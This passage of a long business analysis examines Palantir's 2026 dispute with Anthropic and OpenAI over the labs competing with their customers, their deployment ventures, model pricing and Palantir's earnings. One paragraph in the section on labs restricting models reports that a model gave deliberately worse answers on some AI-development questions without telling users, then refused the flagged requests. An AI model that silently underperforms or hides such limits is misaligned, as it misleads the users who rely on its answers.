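Canva, which had worked on the same tool, remained a partner. Claude Design uses Canva's design engine, according to The Next Web's *Canva becomes the design layer inside Claude with new Anthropic partnership*, and Anthropic lets users send finished work to Canva for more editing. So a design partner can also gain a new source of customers, at least as long as the lab finds the arrangement useful.

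### Cursor

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding tool that competed with Cursor, a customer and heavy user of Anthropic's models. Claude Code later largely eclipsed Cursor in popularity, according to Kahn.

Jason Calacanis's charge that Anthropic built the tool with Cursor's data goes further, and it remains only an allegation.

Anthropic wouldn't have needed the data. Its own programmers could tell it what a coding tool should do, and it could see from its bills that a company selling such a tool was buying a lot of tokens. Records of which suggestions programmers kept and which they deleted are probably the most useful for improving a code editor. Cursor would have had most of these, because programmers make that choice in its editor after the model has finished its answer.

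Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to sell to programmers directly. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in Cursor, attributes part of Cursor's appeal to how easily programmers could switch between models. This meant Anthropic could lose a programmer to OpenAI inside a product it didn't control.

### Eli Lilly

Eli Lilly makes medicines, so its case is a harder test of Kahn's distinction. BetaKit's *Does Anthropic want to eat your business?* (2026) reports that shortly before Karp's interview, Anthropic announced a science product, named the drug companies Sanofi and Novo Nordisk as clients, and said it would soon start developing drugs itself. Anthropic had already partnered with Lilly and other drug makers. Chamath Palihapitiya had been warning the labs' customers that they were "letting the fox into the henhouse".

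This order of events doesn't establish that Anthropic used anything of Lilly's. Anthropic described its program as a way to improve its science tools. Kahn thought it was unclear whether the company would try to sell a drug itself or leave that to a pharmaceutical partner. If it left sales to a partner, Lilly would gain another possible supplier of drug candidates, much like the small biotechnology firms that large drug makers already buy from.

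A new medicine needs years of trials, so Lilly would have plenty of warning. Still, the announcement makes Kahn's distinction between software and everything else look weaker. The distinction holds well for a business that depends on factories or farmland, but much of the value in early drug research comes from knowing which molecule to try next, and a lab that sells intelligence may reasonably think it can do that.

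### Tools for an industry, or entry into it

Anthropic's products give considerable support to David Sacks's charge that the company watches where value is being created and then moves in, a charge that doesn't depend on stolen data. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) reported that The Information had counted 13 Anthropic tools for particular kinds of work in June, beginning with Claude Code and most recently including agents for financial services, Claude for Legal and Claude for Small Business. Anthropic used to tell customers before launching something that might compete with them, but no longer always did.

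Kahn replied that building tools that make a model easier to use in an industry is "hardly the same thing" as entering that industry. He called it far-fetched that Anthropic itself meant to enter all these fields.

Both men have a point, because they are thinking of different customers. Anthropic isn't going to represent clients in court, so a law firm that buys Claude for Legal gets a new tool without a new competitor. But Anthropic now competes with companies that sell legal software built on Claude, while also supplying them. Sacks, a software investor, would naturally notice those companies. Kahn was answering on behalf of the Fortune 500, most of which are more like the law firm.

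A contract can forbid a lab to train on a customer's prompts or pass on its secrets, but it can't easily forbid the lab's managers to notice that the customer's token purchases have tripled, or to read in the newspaper that its product is a success. The customer could more realistically ask for six months' notice before the lab launches a competing product, which would at least give the customer time to prepare.

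Fear of losing business should restrain the labs somewhat. After the Figma affair, several founders concluded that Anthropic could launch a competing tool at any time and began seriously considering cheaper open models, according to Bu Shuqing's *“不作死就不会死”，硅谷开始反Anthropic，Claude产品被强令封杀*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Sarah Sachs, who leads AI at the software company Notion, thought some companies had perhaps been too trusting.

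By October, two larger customers, Meta and Microsoft, were also trying to reduce their employees' use of Claude, according to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*. Both sell their own AI and had plenty of reasons besides distrust. But Anthropic depends heavily on a few large customers, so alarming many of them could seriously hurt its revenue.

### The labs send in their engineers

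Palantir's situation is closer to Figma's than to Boeing's. Palantir sells software and the work of adapting it to each customer, and in May both labs set up companies to do that kind of work.

Anthropic went first, on 4 May, with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Their new company would serve mid-sized businesses that lack the staff to set up advanced AI, such as community banks, regional health systems and manufacturers. According to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), a typical job starts with a small team finding out where Claude could help most. Engineers then build tools to fit how the customer's staff already work, and provide long-term support. In Anthropic's example, they work with doctors and IT staff at a group of medical practices to build software that reduces time spent on documentation and billing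 codes.

The venture is worth $1.5 billion, according to JBizNews' *Anthropic Forms $1.5 Billion Enterprise AI Services Firm* (2026). It is a separate firm, but Anthropic's engineers work inside its team, according to GIC (2026), a Singaporean investment fund that backs the venture.

OpenAI followed a week later with the OpenAI Deployment Company, which Karp mocked in June. OpenAI owns a majority of it and launched it with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (OpenAI, 2026). It agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm that had worked for Tesco and Virgin Atlantic, to get about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which would give it hundreds of engineers in total, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

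OpenAI calls these people Forward Deployed Engineers, a title that echoes Palantir's "forward deployed model". They look for the most valuable uses of AI, choose a few with the customer's managers, and then work inside the organization to connect the models to its data, tools, controls and business processes. That description would also fit Palantir's work on the late-truck application quite well.

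The labs have copied Palantir's way of working more closely than its product. Their engineers build around the labs' own models, whereas Palantir lets a customer choose among several. Palantir also brings a platform it has developed over two decades, while the labs' May announcements describe systems built for each customer and nothing quite like the Ontology.

Palantir and the labs are also not always after the same customers. A community bank could never afford what Palantir's largest customers pay. In *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, Lichtenberg (2026) saw the largest consulting firms as facing direct competition from Anthropic's venture for now. Three consultancies, McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini, invested in OpenAI's venture. But OpenAI's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, some of which must be large enough to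 interest Palantir.

OpenAI said openly that it expected the partnership to help it "learn faster, generalize the most effective solution patterns", and take the lessons to other organizations. This comes closer to Karp's fear about alpha than anything in the labs' data policies. An engineer who spends six months on one manufacturer's delivery schedule will build a better one for the next manufacturer. A confidentiality clause protects the first company's forecasts and customer list, but the engineer will still remember that planners should first check which customers will accept a delay.

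A company can learn from its customers without training a model on their data. Consultants have always carried experience from one client to another, and Palantir's engineers do the same. Even Field told Stratechery that the more people do in Figma, the better Figma can understand their needs, with their permission. A good part of Palantir's business depends on this kind of learning, so Karp can't consistently object to the practice itself.

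### Could coding agents rebuild Palantir's work?

Coding agents make it cheaper for a customer's programmers or a lab's engineers to build an alternative to Palantir's software. This may be a bigger threat to Palantir than either deployment company.

How much agents lower the cost of a project depends on how much of the work is writing code. Suppose connecting a manufacturer's systems costs $10 million, of which $4 million pays for writing and testing software. The other $6 million pays for finding out which of three conflicting stock records is right, settling who may change a delivery date, and persuading two departments to use the same system. If agents cut the cost of the software by 80%, the project still costs $6.8 million. To halve the total, they would also have to cut the cost of the slower, human work.

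These figures are invented, and agents can also help with some of the other work, such as comparing the stock records. But Palantir's engineers do much of the work they are paid for in meetings. A company that built its own version in a month might then find that nobody had decided who could approve what.

Palantir's engineers can also use agents to finish work sooner, which would lower the company's costs but make it harder to justify charging tens of millions of dollars a year. If agents can rebuild a customer's permissions and connections on another system, they also weaken the lock-in that Stardog and others complained about.

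No company seems to have published a direct comparison, which would be more useful than any of these arguments. The manufacturer could have two teams build the same application for late deliveries, one on AIP and one with coding agents and an ordinary database, and compare costs and errors after a year.

### If a lab restricts or reprices its models

Palantir still needs the labs for their best models, and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic had already shown how awkward it is to lose access to one. A lab could also restrict a model on its own initiative. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the model gave worse answers to some questions about AI development without telling the user, according to Bu. Anthropic later apologized and made the restriction visible, but still refused the requests it flagged. It said the rule was a defense against foreign adversaries.

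This could affect Palantir's sovereign AI product. Training Nemotron on a customer's records is AI development, so engineers who asked Claude for help with it might run into the restriction. The labs' ban on using output to develop competing models could also apply. A strict lawyer at Anthropic might object if engineers trained Nemotron on a proposal that Claude wrote and a planner approved. A model for choosing warehouses probably doesn't compete with Claude, but Palantir would want that settled in writing before selling the idea to hundreds of customers.

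Figma, which uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, is an example of how paying for AI models can reduce a software company's profits. Its gross margin fell from about 92% to 86% over 2025, which The Decoder attributed to the cost of running AI. On $1 billion of annual revenue, a drop of six percentage points reduces gross profit by $60 million.

Palantir's exposure to a lab's price increases depends on who pays for the tokens. If a customer pays Palantir $20 million a year, including $1 million for model use, a doubling of the lab's prices costs Palantir five percentage points of margin on the contract. If the customer uses its own model subscription, the customer pays the increase instead. In either case, Palantir can move routine work to a cheaper model, so a lab would struggle to sustain a large increase while its competitors were close behind. According to the podcast-summary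 service Shortform (2026), Sacks thought Anthropic's high prices depended on staying about six months ahead of open models.

A lab's own deployment business also gets its tokens more cheaply than Palantir does. Suppose the $1 million of tokens costs the lab $400,000 to supply. Its deployment company could then bid $600,000 less than Palantir for the same work, and the lab would be no worse off than if it had sold Palantir the tokens. That discount is 3% of a $20 million contract, where the customer would probably choose on other grounds, but 30% of a $2 million contract with the same token use. Palantir is therefore safest with its largest customers and has more to fear in the market Anthropic's venture is targeting.

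### What investors worry about

The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* reported that by September, Figma, Workday, Amazon and Microsoft were offering new discounts on AI products. Palantir's share price in July already reflected expectations of years of rapid growth at good margins, so competition from the labs could make the shares look overpriced without ruining the company.

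The best-known bet against Palantir shows that Michael Burry thought the company was badly overpriced, but it can't have been a verdict on the labs' deployment companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet founded. Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, disclosed in November 2025 that his fund held options to sell five million Palantir shares. The $912 million reported in headlines was the value of the shares. Burry said he had paid only $9.2 million for the options, which let him sell at $50 a share until 2027. Palantir would have had to fall another 60% from its close on the day of Karp's July interview to reach that price, although such options can gain value well before then.

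Kahn heard a theory from a friend in finance that concerns the labs' stock market listings rather than Palantir's products. In December 2025, banks were preparing for SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to list their shares within 18 months, according to The Information. By August 2026, Anthropic was reportedly aiming for an October listing at a valuation of $2 trillion. If it sold 5% of its shares at that price, buyers would need $100 billion. Some would use cash, and others would sell shares they already owned.

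Palantir's shares would be a natural choice to sell. While the labs were private, Palantir was one of the few fast-growing AI companies a fund manager could buy on the stock market. Once Anthropic listed, the same manager could buy the company whose models Palantir rents. Bankers worried instead that the labs' early investors would sell their stakes soon after the listings, which would push down the labs' shares and might even make Palantir's look better.

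### Karp's reply

Karp responds that a model is worth little to a business without an application layer. He made a version of this argument to investors in November 2025, when he answered Burry by saying it was crazy to bet against chips and ontology. He praised the same two things on CNBC eight months later.

The labs have more or less conceded the first half of his argument. In May, OpenAI wrote that building powerful models is "only part of the work", and Anthropic wrote that putting Claude into a company's core operations takes hands-on engineering. Neither would have raised billions of dollars to send engineers to customers if the models could do the job alone. But customers may not buy the remaining work from Palantir. If the application layer is where the money is, as Karp keeps telling investors, the labs have a strong incentive to build one too.

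Palantir's better defense is that it has no model of its own to sell. Field told Stratechery that a software company should always be able to swap one model for another, and many of Palantir's customers presumably want the same flexibility. A manufacturer that wants to be able to drop Claude next year has little reason to hire Anthropic's engineers to build its systems around Claude.

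## Late July to December 2026: Palantir's results and Karp's later attacks

In late July, Karp said that Amodei was not the "caricature" people imagine, but that the AI companies were "wildly unlikable". He had drawn much the same distinction in June, when he described enjoying his arguments with Amodei but being unable to stand the industry. At the end of the month, Palantir joined other technology companies in a public letter against regulating open AI, according to *Palantir CEO Says Closed AI Is "Bourgeois"* (Hong, 2026). Open AI here presumably means open models, which Palantir needs for its sovereign AI product.

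On 3 August Palantir reported revenue of $1.935 billion for April to June, 93% more than a year earlier. Revenue from American businesses rose 149% to $764 million. The company also raised its 2026 revenue forecast to about $8.15 billion, as Fore (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp celebrates 93% revenue growth as stock soars*. "For the first time people believe us," Karp told investors. In the earnings release, quoted by SiliconANGLE, he called Palantir the only company that had shown it could "transform tokens into actual economic value".

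The quarter ended on 30 June, the day after Palantir and Nvidia announced their product and the day before Karp's CNBC interview, so neither can have contributed much to the 93%. The revenue came almost entirely from things Palantir was already selling, although its executives talked a great deal about sovereign AI that evening. Chief technology officer Shyam Sankar credited AIP and the engineers Palantir places with customers, according to CX Dive.

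### Karp gives the labs a motive

On CNBC, Karp had made his worst accusations in the voice of a customer, but on the August earnings call he made them himself. He said companies were paying for the labs to "migrate your IP, your know-how, your expertise to their model", as Barchart quoted him, "so that they can build a competitive business that doesn't require your business". This went further than his position in July, when he had wanted customers to ask whether a provider would enter their business.

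Karp also said the labs act for "what they believe are moral reasons". According to him, they think they are superior to their customers and "deserve to colonize your enterprise". He may have been developing this view for a while, since in June he had called the labs' faith in future models "largely religious". But it's an odd explanation, because a lab could start selling legal software simply to make money.

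An accusation about moral motives is also harder for the labs to rebut. OpenAI can show a customer a contract or an audit report, but it can't prove that its managers don't feel superior. The motive has no bearing on whether a customer's know-how ends up in a model.

In his letter to shareholders, published the same day, Karp was less certain about intent. He wrote that the labs were trying to seize their customers' means of production "whether intentionally or not", in Hong's English version. The translation is rough and renders what must be Anthropic as "Upwardy", so Karp's own wording may differ. Hong noted that Karp was borrowing from Marx, with the labs as the bourgeoisie and ordinary companies as the proletariat. Karp also wrote that his customers had "declined to become vassal states of the language labs", according to Constellation Research's *Palantir's Q2 shines, CEO Karp says it's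 benefiting from LLM economics revolt*.

The word "paying" also changes the accusation. If customers knowingly pay to have their expertise moved into a lab's model, that is a terrible deal but not theft. The labs' standard business contracts include no such deal, because they forbid the labs from training on customers' text without permission.

Ryan Taylor, Palantir's chief revenue officer and chief legal officer, made the most specific allegation on the call. He said companies that don't use Palantir are paying to give away their secrets, which then "become the training data embedded in the foundations of all future models", according to the transcript in StatementDog's *Palantir Technologies Inc. (PLTR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. That can't be true of all future models, because OpenAI doesn't receive what a company sends to Anthropic. Taylor gave no example, and Fore noted that the labs dispute the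 charge.

Taylor was also describing different companies from the ones Karp had described in July. Karp had been passing on what people he dealt with told him, whereas Taylor said that enterprises not using Palantir see their token meters spin without getting value. Palantir has much less reason to know how those companies are doing.

Sankar was more careful. He said businesses had begun to notice that some of their partners "were building things that were competitive to you", which fairly describes what happened to Figma. He added that a company's alpha lies partly in the traces its use of AI leaves, including the model's reasoning, and that companies cannot yet control them. He said this three weeks before Fish published his argument about reasoning tokens.

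Karp softened when an analyst asked what he had learned from a "sovereignty boot camp" Palantir had held for executives. He said the executives understood the danger but needed to learn what to do about it, "with us preferably, but also without us". His examples included how to write contracts and how to work with closed models. In his prepared remarks, he had warned against "unprotected interaction" with frontier models. So he still accepted, as he had conceded on CNBC, that a business can use a closed model on the right terms.

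Palantir was still building on other companies' models too. Sankar told investors that AIP lets a customer decide "where you run your weights versus theirs, workflow by workflow".

### A contest with a lab

Sankar described a large Silicon Valley technology company that had a frontier lab and its deployment team compete against AIP and Palantir's engineers. By his account, the lab chose to automate the handling of support tickets and delivered nothing of value. Palantir built groups of agents that recommended changes to marketing, packaging and prices for each of the company's customers. He said "the lab was shown the door" and Palantir won a contract worth $10 million a year.

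Sankar said "Same customer, same time line, same models," and concluded that AIP and Palantir's engineers were the only difference. But the two teams worked on different problems. Better pricing can bring in new revenue, while automating tickets mostly saves staff time, so Palantir may have won partly by choosing the more valuable task. Choosing well is a skill that customers pay Palantir for, but it isn't evidence about whose software is better.

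If "same models" means that Palantir used the lab's own models, then tokens from a frontier lab produced work that a customer valued at $10 million a year. That would fit Karp's milder claim that a model needs the right software around it, but contradict his claim that the tokens are worthless.

Sankar also said that within 24 hours of installing Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, Palantir found five real customer tasks on which Nemotron beat frontier models without extra training. He didn't say how many tasks Palantir had tried. If Nemotron had a one-in-ten chance of beating them on any given task, 50 tries would produce about five wins. A customer with one of those five tasks should use the cheaper model, but the result is little help in choosing a model for other tasks.

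### The third quarter

Palantir reported again on 2 November, this time on a quarter that fell entirely after the interview and the Nvidia announcement. Revenue passed $2 billion for the first time. The company attributed its especially strong growth among American businesses to demand for sovereign AI, according to 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the earnings call. The table compares the two quarters, with year-on-year growth in brackets. Contract value is the total customers agreed to pay over the life of contracts signed in the quarter.

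| | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $1.94 billion (93%) | $2.31 billion (96%) |
| Revenue from American businesses | $764 million (149%) | $984 million (148%) |
| Revenue from the US government | $809 million (90%) | $953 million (96%) |
| Contract value, all customers | $3.37 billion (49%) | $2.92 billion (6%) |
| Contract value, American businesses | $2.13 billion (153%) | $1.5 billion (11%) |

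If Karp's attack or the new product had set off a rush to Palantir, it should have appeared first in Palantir's revenue from American businesses. That revenue grew at almost exactly the same rate before and after. The product may well have helped sustain this extraordinary rate, which gets harder to keep up as a company grows, but the rapid growth had already begun.

Contract value grew only 6%, far more slowly than revenue, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir Q3 2026* (2026) advised investors to watch the gap. Revenue partly reflects contracts signed earlier, so a long slowdown in signings would eventually slow revenue growth. But this was only one quarter, and a single three-year deal of nearly $370 million had inflated the spring figure. The $1.5 billion in contracts that American businesses signed in the summer was still the second-highest total Palantir had ever reported for them.

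Taylor opened the November call with customers' results. Several had started with a small trial and then bought much more, according to the machine-generated transcript in 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). An industrial materials company went from a trial costing nearly $3 million to a contract worth $29 million a year. A sports company went from $1.6 million to about $21 million. Taylor didn't list the trials that led nowhere, but these examples are good evidence that buyers find Palantir's product useful, since they had tried it before they committed.

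He also had the first named customers to support the claim that a trained open model can beat a frontier one. L3Harris, a defense contractor, had fine-tuned open models on its own data. Taylor said that in less than 48 hours the result outperformed the frontier model L3Harris had been using and cut costs by 95%.

This is closer to the fair test described earlier than anything Karp offered in July, because a real customer compared two models on its own work. But Taylor called the results preliminary, and he didn't say what the task was, how L3Harris scored the answers or whether the 95% accounted for chips and engineers' time. L3Harris had also found a use for the frontier model before replacing it, so its experience supports the complaint that the labs charge too much for some jobs, but not the complaint that customers get nothing.

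Nvidia, Palantir's partner, reported that after training on Nvidia's own records, its smallest model beat its largest "by a large gap". The test didn't include OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. More importantly, Nvidia can now retrain the small model on a single chip in a couple of hours, so it matters much less that fine-tuned weights go out of date quickly.

A third customer, the construction firm McCarthy, expects to save 30,000 hours a year, about 15 people's working time, by using a trained Nemotron model to turn project requirements into contract language.

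Karp stressed urgency in November. He said in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp* (2026) that sovereign AI was creating "the most dramatic dichotomy between haves and have nots" he had seen in 30 years of business, and that every institution would end up on one side or the other. In his letter, he wrote that every industry would "either be remade or set briskly aside", as quoted by Gerut (2026) in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*. In July he had blamed the labs for frightening people about what AI would do to them, but his own sales pitch was similar and presented Palantir as the way to be safe.

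Karp's growth goal was also higher than Palantir's own forecast. In August he said he was pushing the business to grow for the next 18 months at least as fast as its American commercial side. To match that side's 149% annual growth, Palantir would need revenue of about $3.5 billion in the last quarter of 2026. The company forecast about $2.65 billion, or 88% growth. Palantir tends to forecast low, but this gap is much larger than the roughly $150 million by which it beat its summer forecast.

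### The shares

Palantir's shares had fallen about 30% in 2026 before the August results, then rose more than 14% in after-hours trading. Fore wrote that investors had worried for a year that businesses would replace Palantir with models bought straight from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that Palantir had gone on the offensive to counter that story. The attack on the labs was therefore also an argument to shareholders. The results supported that argument better than Karp's language could, because Palantir's revenue had nearly doubled, which wouldn't happen if customers were abandoning it.

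By 2 November Palantir's market value was $412.5 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St., or $430 billion, according to Gerut. Its second-quarter profit per share implies about 2.6 billion shares, which puts the share price at roughly $160 or a little more, up from $125.62 at the close on the day of the July interview.

The November results beat analysts' forecasts. The shares rose about 1.5% after the announcement but then dropped 3.6%. South (2026), in *Palantir's CEO Just Sent Wall Street a Message It Won't Soon Forget*, pointed out that investors were selling after the fastest growth Palantir had ever reported as a public company.

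Investors were selling other AI shares too. Gerut described the week before as a "bloodbath" in parts of the technology sector. Intel lost about 29% that week, and Alphabet, Google's parent, had its worst day on record. Investors doubted that returns would keep up with spending on AI. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Another drop on 4 December left it at 24,187, Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

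Doubts about whether AI pays could hurt Palantir, because a company that cuts its AI budget may also spend less on Palantir. Karp might have expected Palantir to benefit from those doubts, as he had been saying since June that businesses were wasting money on tokens and was selling a remedy. Gerut called the company a bellwether for confidence that AI software would produce revenue, and investors who lost that confidence had little reason to keep its stock.

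### The labs after July

Anthropic spent the summer preparing to sell shares. According to Fortune, it told prospective investors in August that its revenue had more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, and that it had made an operating profit on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs. It had filed for a listing by the time its third-quarter figures emerged.

Anthropic's results partly fit Karp's 1 July claim that only chips and the application layer make money in AI, while everyone else grows at a loss. By its own adjusted measure, Anthropic had made an operating profit in the quarter that had just ended, but it returned to an operating loss in the third quarter.

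In August and September, both labs also moved toward letting business customers keep their stored text themselves, which partly answers Karp's question about where a provider keeps the data. But neither offered to stay out of its customers' businesses, and by August that was his main complaint.

### Reading Palantir's growth

Karp treated the results as proof. Fore reported that in August he told people who had doubted Palantir that they could believe its 149% growth instead. That growth is good evidence that American businesses want what Palantir sells. It would be evidence against the labs only if those businesses were buying from Palantir instead of the labs, and most of the figures don't seem consistent with that.

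Much of Palantir's growth came from existing customers. In the second quarter, its revenue from American commercial customers rose 149% from a year earlier while the number of those customers rose 35%, so the average one was paying about 84% more. Across the whole company, existing customers were paying 57% more than a year before. Karp said some older customers who had used only Foundry now wanted the rest of Palantir's software because of sovereign AI. That may be true, but a company can use more of Palantir's software and more of Claude at the same time, and if it runs Claude through AIP, using Palantir more may increase its use of Claude.

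The same reasoning would also vindicate Anthropic. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Palantir's quarterly revenue grew by about $0.9 billion and Anthropic's by about $10.7 billion. In the third quarter, when Karp's accusations were widely known, Palantir's grew by another $0.4 billion and Anthropic's by about $5.5 billion. Palantir can't use its rising sales as proof that its customers get value without accepting that the labs' customers were getting a great deal of it too.

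Palantir's revenue from businesses outside the United States was about $184 million in the third quarter, up only about a fifth in a year and barely changed since the spring. This is even harder to reconcile with a worldwide revolt over control of data, since foreign companies have at least as much reason as American ones to worry about sending their secrets to a lab in San Francisco. Karp told investors in August that growth in Europe "sucks". Some foreign customers may want independence from Palantir as well as from the AI labs.

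None of these figures help establish whether a lab has taken anyone's know-how, because a hospital that believes the accusation will buy protection whether or not it is true. Palantir could provide more evidence about the labs by publishing the share of AIP's tokens that run on customer-owned models and how that share has changed since July. It should be rising fast if customers are giving up on the labs.
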